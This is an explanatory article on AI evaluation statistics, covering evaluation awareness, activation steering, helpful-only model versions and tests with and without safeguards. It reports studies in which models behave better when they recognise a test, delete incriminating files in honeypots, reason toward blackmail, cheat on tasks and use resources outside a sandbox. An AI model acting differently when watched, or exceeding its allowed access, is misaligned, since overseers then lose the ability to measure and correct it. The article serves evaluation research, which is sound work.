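Hua and colleagues found changes in opposite directions on BBQ. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while biased answers about men rose by 7%. Across all the models, the changes were only −1.1% and +1.6%. They also highlight a fall of 14.1% and a rise of 18.6%, but those come from different models, so they couldn't have cancelled in any one model's score. The tests also cover many groups, so the most extreme results are partly due to chance.

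Averaging over different prompts can also hide opposite changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured whether pressure from a user makes a model abandon its wrong answers more often than its right ones. One model scored −16.5 points when the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, meaning it abandoned right answers more often, and +17.5 when the user merely expressed doubt. Someone who saw only the average, +0.5, might conclude that pressure affected right and wrong answers about equally.

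One solution is to average the sizes of the scores and ignore their signs, which gives 0.30 for the two groups in the example. But chance variation then no longer cancels out. With 100 answers per group, a completely unbiased model could have an average size of about 0.08. Evaluators should therefore compare the result with that of a rerun and also report each group's score.

### When the mix of test items changes

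An average can also stay flat because the test changed. In *Simpson's paradox*, a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a new model does better on both the openly harmful requests and the disguised ones in a safety test, but the evaluators have also added more disguised requests. If models do worse on disguised requests than on open ones, the average score can stay the same.

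| | Open requests: harm rate | Disguised requests: harm rate | Number of each | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old test | 10% | 40% | 800 and 200 | 16% |
| New model, new test | 5% | 30% | 560 and 440 | 16% |
| New model, old test | 5% | 30% | 800 and 200 | 10% |

The overall rate stays at 16% because the harder test hides the model's improvement. With 400 open and 600 disguised requests, the rate would have risen to 20%, and the better model would have looked worse. This is masking, but it isn't offsetting, because only one of the two changes is in the model. Giving each type of request the same weight in both tests, as in the last row, removes the problem.

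Gringras's overall scores can also mislead, because they don't all average the same benchmarks. In the direct configuration, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 85.2%, but Gemini's average leaves out sycophancy, on which every model did badly. On the other three benchmarks alone, Opus 4.6 scored about 94%, which is higher than Gemini's score.

### A flat result without evidence of offsetting

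A flat average doesn't always contain large opposing changes. In a randomized trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with biology laboratory work. All 153 participants could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. The main outcome was completion of a series of core tasks, which 5.2% of participants with AI access achieved, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

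The estimate for individual tasks was in the opposite direction. AI help appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone might conclude that AI improved people's skills on single tasks while something else, such as too much trust in its advice, stopped them from finishing the series.

The trial doesn't establish this. The completion rates correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. The 95% interval for the effect on completion is roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI help could have raised completion, lowered it or had no effect. Completion was also so close to zero that even a real improvement in skill might hardly show. The positive estimate for single tasks could be due to chance too. As with an update that has no total effect, showing offsetting would require clear evidence of both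 a helpful component and a harmful one. The trial provides neither, and its interval is too wide to show that AI help made no difference.

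## Test recognition and measured behaviour

A model's behaviour in a test can also depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Training may make the model behave worse in ordinary use and also make it quicker to recognise an artificial situation. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, these two changes push the measured rate of bad behaviour in opposite directions.

### The mixture formula

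Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Then

measured rate = *r* × (rate when recognised) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when not recognised).

In the invented example below, the rate is the share of runs in which the model takes a *misaligned* action, meaning one its developer and user would not want.

| Version | Tests recognised | Rate when recognised | Rate when not recognised | Measured rate |
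|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| New | 60% | 2% | 18% | 8.4% |

In ordinary use, where little suggests a test, the new version would misbehave almost twice as often as the old one. If the recognition rate had stayed at 20%, the measured misbehaviour rate would have risen to 14.8%.

An evaluator who knows *r* and the rate when the model recognises a test can solve the formula for the rate when it doesn't, but this gets harder as the model recognises more tests. If it recognises the test in 95 of 100 runs, only five runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. Even if it behaves well in all five, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could be as high as 45%.

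Those five runs may also be unusual. A model is more likely to recognise a contrived scenario as a test, and the contrivance itself may make the model more or less likely to misbehave. Comparing recognised with unrecognised runs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, just as an unmeasured common cause biases a mediation analysis. To measure that effect, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same.

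### Covert actions and awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests how models behave, published a study of a training method meant to reduce covert actions. According to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*, they found that reasoning about being evaluated caused a model to take fewer covert actions. A fall in covert actions after training could therefore come partly from the model's greater awareness that it is being evaluated.

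Awareness of being tested can rise without any safety training. In a separate capabilities-focused training run, it rose from 2% to 20.6%, which cut the share of unaware test runs from 98% to 79.4%. Suppose the model never acted covertly when aware of the test. Its measured rate of covert actions would then fall by 19%, even if its behaviour when unaware did not change. If its rate when unaware rose from 10% to 12.3% at the same time, the measured rate would stay at about 9.8%.

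A fall much larger than 19% would need another cause, unless the model also recognised many tests without mentioning them.

### Suppressing the idea of a test

Developers try to suppress test recognition inside a model to find out how the model would behave without it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, and certain directions in these numbers correspond to concepts. For example, researchers can find a direction for fiction by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then shift the activations in the opposite direction while the model runs, a technique called *steering*.

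Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 14 such directions. Four came from pairs of sentences like the pair above. The other ten were *features*, directions that a separate tool had extracted from the activations, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The main test used 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody is keeping logs.

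| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited | Older Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

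Steering might make any model behave worse just by disturbing it. As a control, Anthropic pushed the model equally hard along ten random features. Stated awareness fell less than with the chosen features, and the model took no misaligned actions. This suggests that the content of the chosen directions mattered, but it doesn't prove that the idea of a test caused the effect. A direction could combine that idea with something like ethical caution, though this is less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

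In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning about the deletion that usually precedes such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. Researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled text, and a classifier removed garbled transcripts, but subtler damage could have remained.

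Sonnet 4 was not steered, so its 11% on the honeypots may already include some benefit from recognising tests, and its rate without recognition could be higher. If the new model does better even with its awareness suppressed, it has probably improved for other reasons too. This argument assumes that steering removed most of the awareness. It is strong for research sabotage, where a few percent is far below 40%, but weak for the honeypots, where sampling error alone could produce the gap between 8–9% and 11% with 100 prompts per model.

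Anthropic also used steering in 50 longer audits, in which another model invented a scenario and played the other parts. Suppressing some of the directions made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to go along with harmful instructions, but not more likely to pursue harmful goals of its own. None of the settings made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models and generally found modest effects. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), with limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in the tests.

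Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the model would run the same check on suspicious requests from real users. Suppressing the check would then remove a protection that also works outside tests, and the steered model would look worse than the deployed one. thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, says this should not be very hard to test. One way would be to see whether the model also treats comparable requests from real users as suspicious, and whether it refuses more of them when it does.

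Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but probably its riskiest. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card, describes a similar pattern in this model. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Yet across six steering conditions, higher awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. We would expect the opposite if awareness only restrained the model, so the conditions may have differed in other ways. *Overview*, from the same summary, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

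Suppressing awareness of being tested affected deception and important omissions slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated this awareness much more often than its predecessors and that its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic again described the effects on behaviour as modest.

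Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), statements that they suspected a test appeared more often in their outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

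cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures from the new card. An AI investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was linked to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

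These figures don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can at best fill in *r* in the mixture formula, but neither of the two rates.

Another result from the same release shows that little can be inferred from awareness alone. Help Net Security reports how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

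| Model | Audit transcripts with an awareness score of 6 or more | Used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness in the audits but very different escape rates. Unless awareness followed a different pattern in the sandbox tests, something else must explain most of that difference. Awareness rose and escapes fell from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

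### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

The easiest way to measure *r* is to count the runs in which a model says it may be in a test, but this misses runs in which it recognises the test without saying so. In one Sonnet 4.5 honeypot, the model refused to delete files and did not mention a test, but suppressing a test-related direction made it delete them. The refusal may therefore have depended on unstated awareness of the test, although the steering could also have changed something else.

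Anthropic also ran each honeypot ten times on an earlier snapshot of the model, without steering. Even among runs that didn't mention a test, the strength of the test-related features predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. Steering can't explain this result, but the features accounted for only a small part of the difference between runs.

A model may also mention being tested more often without having become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier models. If recognition didn't change between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, using 3.5% and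 16.6% as recognition rates in the mixture formula would give a false account of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

Steering has a related weakness. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness of being tested without much effect on its unstated awareness. A small change in behaviour could then mean that recognition hardly matters, or that the model still recognised most of the tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that could help to distinguish these explanations. It uses models trained to act differently in tests, so researchers can check whether suppressing awareness brings out behaviour they already know is there.

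Anthropic has sometimes decided that a test is no longer worth reporting in full. One example is its suite of extreme scenarios, in which a model might blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The suite consisted of many variants of just three stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that it recognised them. Anthropic withheld the full results because it expected the model to recognise other variants without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

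### What the model thinks the test is for

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. According to Gravity7, researchers at Google DeepMind put their Gemini model in artificial scenarios and found that the effect depended on how Gemini interpreted the scenario's purpose. When it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it took more unethical actions, and in one run it reasoned that blackmail was the solution to the puzzle.

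Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The article reports that success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, depending on the model.

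The models labelled 57.0–83.7% of test cases as tests, but also 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Ordinary use is therefore also a mixture of cases a model takes to be tests and cases it takes to be real, with a smaller *r*. A model that acts on these labels will sometimes treat a real warning as fake.

Many models guessed wrongly what the test measured. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as part of an attack. This difference doesn't show that the wrong guess caused the failure, because a confusing scenario could cause both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also told models what the objective was. Success rose substantially when they named the right objective and fell when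 they named the wrong one.

Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. The statement may have had offsetting effects, leading the models to the right objective in some attempts and the wrong one in others. It may also have had little effect on any attempt. To find out, researchers would have to sort the attempts by inferred objective, both with and without the statement.

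The mixture formula also shows that a flat score can hide an improvement when a model performs worse on tests it recognises. Suppose a model respects 80% of warnings when it doesn't recognise a test and 50% when it does, and it recognises 20% of tests. Its score is 74%. A new version respects 90% of warnings when it doesn't recognise a test, still respects 50% when it does, and recognises 40% of tests. Its score is also 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 90 = 74%, although it has become safer for most users.

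### Checking tests against real use

Comparing test results with real use doesn't require editing a model's internals, because it measures the behaviour that the test is supposed to predict. However, matching real cases are hard to find. According to Infobae, the matching in the Codex comparison was approximate, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Rare and serious misconduct is also hard to study this way, since real opportunities for it may be few, and developers may not want to wait for them.

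A test can misjudge how often models behave well and still be useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that the test could help to rank models even though it underestimated how often they respected warnings, but the evidence is limited because it covers only six models.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations, with the rest of the environment simulated. These tests look more natural than invented stories, but a model may still recognise them if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. An unchanged test can therefore become less realistic as models improve, which raises *r* even if nobody trains for it. Repeating the comparison with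 real use for each new model would reveal this.

The evidence from use of Sonnet 4.5 was reassuring. A monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions while Anthropic's staff used early versions for programming, and Anthropic found no increase in concerning behaviour compared with earlier models. thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model also improved in tests it could not distinguish from ordinary requests. But programming for Anthropic's staff offers few of the temptations in a honeypot, so good behaviour there doesn't show how the model would behave if it met those temptations in real use.

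### The closest cases to full offsetting

The interventions show that one of the two routes exists, because changing a model's awareness of a test, or its view of the test's purpose, can change how it behaves. None of these results shows full offsetting, which would require evidence from the same test that recognition rose, the model behaved worse when it didn't recognise the test, and the overall rate stayed flat.

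The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to an example of offsetting. Without steering, it took misaligned actions in slightly more than 0% of honeypots, well below Sonnet 4's 11%. When Anthropic suppressed some of the directions linked to test awareness, the snapshot's rate rose above Sonnet 4's. The snapshot may therefore have been more prone to misaligned actions than Sonnet 4, with test recognition more than offsetting the difference. But Sonnet 4's rate might also have risen under the same suppression, and without that experiment we can't say which model had the worse propensity. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 was less sensitive to the same steering, which Anthropic takes as evidence that later training also improved its behaviour independently of awareness.

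A small outside experiment with Fable 5.2 leaves a similar question open. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot task that gives agents a chance to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
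| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating without the line fell by 23 points, from 57% for Fable 5.1 to 34% for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test in some of these runs. If it recognised the test in 46% of them and cheated in 7% of those, its cheating rate in the remaining runs would have to be about 57% to produce the observed 34%. That is the same rate as Fable 5.1's, so the whole improvement would come from recognition. If it recognised the test in 60% of runs, its rate in the rest would have to be about 75%, much worse than Fable 5.1's. If it recognised the test in hardly any runs, almost all of the improvement would be real.

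The calculation assumes that the added line has the same effect as the model's own suspicion that it is being tested. That may be wrong, because the line also gives the model a hint about what the benchmark measures, and in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments naming the objective mattered more than announcing a test. peralice calls the results very tentative. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The next step would be to count how often each version suspected a test without the line, and how often it cheated in the runs where it didn't suspect one.

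## Testing models with and without safeguards

Developers can turn off a filter or train a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but they can't easily switch off a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Testing a model with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards affect the results. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed that AI companies report dangerous capabilities measured before safeguards are added and refusals measured afterwards. They also asked for a test of how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards.

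### Four models in early 2025

Bowen and colleagues tried the proposal on four models that were current at the time. Companies don't release versions without safeguards, so the researchers estimated capability from the released models. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which sound harmless enough that the models almost never refuse them. To measure refusals, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, then kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

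OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, and the other three complied with 10–15%. The table shows which of the proposal's four combinations each model falls into, first with 60% as the highest acceptable accuracy and then with 80%.

| Dangerous capability | Refusal | Main precaution | Models, 60% limit | Models, 80% limit |
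|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Little needed, perhaps even with open weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| No | Weak | Better safeguards before the next model | None | GPT-4o |
| Yes | Strong | Restricted access and protection against theft | o1 | None |
| Yes | Weak | Stronger safeguards before any deployment | GPT-4o | None |

On a refusal test alone, o1 would have looked similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on a capability test alone, it would have looked similar to GPT-4o.

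The sample had only 39 dangerous requests, so a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six requests. Compliance with five of the 39 is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 27%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was also only about two standard errors below the 60% limit. Bowen and colleagues present the results to illustrate the method, not to judge the four models.

### The two-by-two table

The same design can compare two versions of one model. In the running example, compliance falls from 50% to 25% while success rises from 40% to 80%. If each model would succeed as often on the requests it refuses as on those it answers, the harm rates are as follows.

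| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| New model | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Effect of the upgrade | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

A *simple effect* is the effect of changing one factor while the other stays fixed. The upgrade has a simple effect of +0.40 without safeguards and zero with them. The *interaction*, in the bottom right corner, is the difference between two simple effects. It is the same whether calculated from the upgrade's effects, 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, or the safeguards' effects, −0.60 − (−0.20) = −0.40.

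Stricter safeguards account for only half of the −0.40 interaction. The other half arises because the new model is more capable, so even unchanged safeguards would prevent more harm. If the new model still complied with 50% of requests, its safeguards would lower the harm rate from 0.80 to 0.40, a reduction of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the old model.

The interaction also takes more data to measure than any single rate. With 500 independent requests in each of the four cells, its standard error is about 0.04, roughly twice that of the rate in any one cell.

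The two columns can be combined to forecast the harm rate when safeguards sometimes fail. If attackers get around them on a share *f* of requests, the harm rate is 0.20 + 0.20*f* for the old model and 0.20 + 0.60*f* for the new one. At *f* = 10%, the rates are 0.22 and 0.26. The robustness test that Bowen and colleagues ask for would estimate *f*, though new attacks can always raise *f*.

### Dividing a net change of zero

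How many percentage points capability added to the harm rate, and how many safeguards removed, depends on which change we count first. The same is true of the natural effects in mediation analysis.

| Order | Start | Halfway | End | Due to capability | Due to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Safeguards first | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
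| Average of both | | | | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Each halfway point is a model with one old component and one new one, a combination the two-by-two table doesn't include. If the safeguard is a separate filter, a developer can put the old filter in front of the new model and measure the 0.40. If the safeguard is refusal training, the developer has to calculate the figure or train another model.

Game theorists call the average over all orders the *Shapley value*. It treats both causes alike, which makes it useful for dividing credit between two teams. But no two models in the example have harm rates that differ by 0.15, and a real decision usually determines which change comes first. The relevant change in harm rate is +0.20 for a company that wants to ship the new model before its new safeguards are ready, and −0.10 for one that wants to add the new safeguards to the model it already sells.

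On a logarithmic scale, capability contributes ln 2 (about 0.69) and safeguards −ln 2, whichever change we count first.

Differences in the harm rate are useful for decisions that depend on the amount of harm. With 10,000 harmful requests a month, the new model behind the old safeguards would produce 4,000 successes instead of 2,000. Knowing only that the rate doubled wouldn't give those totals without the starting rate. The logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes, is useful for judging whether safeguards are keeping up. If the success rate rises by another fifth, from 80% to 96%, the compliance rate has to fall by a sixth, from 25% to about 21%, to keep the harm rate at 0.20.

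The logarithmic scale also has problems. It is undefined at a harm rate of zero, and it treats a rise from one success in 1,000 to two as equal to a rise from 0.40 to 0.80. Its results depend on whether evaluators count successes or failures. For example, Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Mythos 5.2 found 10% more vulnerabilities, or missed 44% fewer. The contributions are also independent of order only if the success rate doesn't depend on which requests the model refuses, an assumption that often fails for conditional attack scores.

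### How developers make a helpful-only model

A developer can take a version of the model from before its harmlessness training, or train the finished model to stop refusing. Bowen and colleagues did the latter with five open-weight Llama 3 models, training them on a small set of harmful requests and full answers. The table shows three of these models, with the original before each arrow and the helpful-only version after it.

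| Model | Right on multiple-choice chemistry | Refused dangerous chemistry requests | Right on those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so the extra training seems to have removed refusals without adding or destroying much knowledge. The last column is harder to explain, because Llama 3.1 70B went from refusing almost half of the requests to refusing one in twelve, yet it got the same share right.

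Worse answers could have offset the greater willingness to answer, but the flat score isn't good evidence of this because it may be the result of a grading problem. Bowen and colleagues don't trust the open-ended accuracy scores. The automated grader gave the original Llama 3.2 3B 18% accuracy while also recording that it refused 84% of the requests, which leaves at most 16% that it could have got right. The sample is also small, since 15% of 39 requests is only six answers.

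Helpful-only versions can differ from the released model in other ways. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot for its expert red teaming, its trials of whether the model helps people plan attacks, and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for automated tests on novel weapons, which refusals were unlikely to affect. Anthropic didn't directly compare the two versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

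An earlier snapshot may be weaker than the released model because it has had less training, but it can also be stronger. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR tested an early version of the model underlying Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

Such differences distort the estimates of both capability and compliance. If the helpful-only version of the new model in the running example still refused 10% of requests, its measured success rate would be 72% instead of 80%. An evaluator who divided the harm rate of 0.20 by 0.72 would then estimate the released model's compliance at 28% instead of 25%. The model would look less capable than it is, and its safeguards would look weaker. A helpful-only version that attempted every request but had lost a tenth of its skill would produce the same figures.

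Counting the remaining refusals would tell these two cases apart. Running both versions on harmless tasks that need the same skills would also help, because the released model should not refuse those.

### Abilities the test doesn't bring out

Even a version that never refuses may score below its real ability in a test. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or training. Suppose evaluators give the old model suitable tools but test the new one with a plain prompt, and the new one succeeds only half as often as it could. The new model then scores 0.40 without safeguards, the same as the old one, and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 with them. The upgrade seems to have halved the harm rate without adding capability, but the new model could succeed twice as often as the old one.

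The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a working answer may care only about the chance of at least one success.

Critics of capability tests argue that unknown prompts or tools could always reveal more capability. Bowen and colleagues reply that companies and regulators should treat the results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. That works for deciding whether a single model is too dangerous, but a comparison between two versions is still unreliable unless the evaluators elicited both versions' capabilities equally well.

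Some protection comes from a model lacking dangerous capabilities in the first place. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that the model is weaker at offensive cybersecurity and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided training it on relevant tasks. A helpful-only version would also be weak at them, because this weakness doesn't come from refusals. However, someone who stole the weights could train the model on those tasks, so the result without safeguards may understate what a thief could eventually do with it.

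### Giving every model the same training

One way to make comparisons fairer is to train all the models on the same kind of task before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as practice with multiple-choice questions. They don't regard this as cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions.

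They compared models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their statistical model was

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*₀) + θ*N* + *r* + ε,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in the main phase of training, *c*₀ is the point at which scores start to rise, *r* is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at the same computing power.

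| Test | Newer models' advantage | After the same task training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The shared training used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other tests to prepare models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more from it than newer ones, and neither of the half-point gaps that remained was statistically significant. Scores still rose steadily with computing power after the training, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the result.

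Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tried to produce the advantage by giving some of the older models task training and comparing them with copies without it. The trained models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, and further training for both groups reduced each gap to 0.6 points. On two other tests, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which suggests the newer models had learned the format rather than memorised the answers.

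Practice of this kind could offset a smaller new model's weaker general ability by making it familiar with the test, so that it ties with its predecessor. In a safety comparison, evaluators could give both versions the same practice on harmless tasks in the test's format, such as ordinary debugging before a cybersecurity test. They should use the trained copies only to measure capability, since fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

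The evidence comes from knowledge and mathematics tests, so differences in dangerous skills may not disappear in the same way. The method measures what a model could do after someone trained it for the task, which matters when weights are open or stolen. But a customer who can only send prompts gets the model as it is, including any advantage from practice.

### What companies report

In early 2025, few companies published results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for both. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often that version refused, and gave no results with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. Its cybersecurity tests "without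 guardrails" used models that still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the versions with safeguards.

Later reports give more of the components, in different forms. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful requests and shows that it refused far more of them when its instructions included a refusal policy. This comparison isolates one safeguard but doesn't measure how useful the answers were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tools and helpful-only versions of the model among the methods that Anthropic disclosed for its tests, and notes that the final rounds used the released version.

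OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each model. Readers can tell from the rating alone that a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but not how far capability has risen since an earlier model with the same rating.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so any difference between their cybersecurity or biology scores comes from the safeguards around the model. Both have had harmlessness training, so measuring the effect of that training would also require a helpful-only version.

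The meaning of "with safeguards" also depends on how a customer reaches the model. When a filter stopped a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. For developers who connected their software directly, the default was to block the request and return a reason. On a cybersecurity test, the same filter could therefore lead to Opus 4.8's score in the apps and a score near zero through a direct connection.

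Reports on Fable 5.2 show why one figure isn't enough to judge safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The filters may have made fewer mistakes, let through more harmful requests, or received a different mix of requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which favours the first explanation. It also acknowledged in June that it had launched Fable 5 with broad filters and planned to make them more precise later. Evaluators could check this explanation by running both sets of filters on the same harmful and harmless requests.

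Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both results would follow if the model had become more willing to comply but no better or worse at recognizing malicious requests. Because customers use the model with the safeguards on, these rates don't predict how much help a malicious customer would get.

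The same card describes the model's handling of harmful requests as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. In longer conversations, however, the model handled requests about biological weapons better and requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic names the categories, so readers can see these opposite changes, which the overall description leaves out.

Some of the information outsiders would need is still unpublished. thezvi complains that Anthropic doesn't say what higher score on its biology tests would have put Mythos 5.2 over the next threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses the scope of its redactions. When a company publishes a rating without the score or threshold behind it, readers can't tell whether a model is just under the limit or far below it.

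### What the rules ask for

Bowen and colleagues found few rules at the time on testing models both with and without safeguards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but it didn't explicitly require test results from both before and after safeguards were applied.

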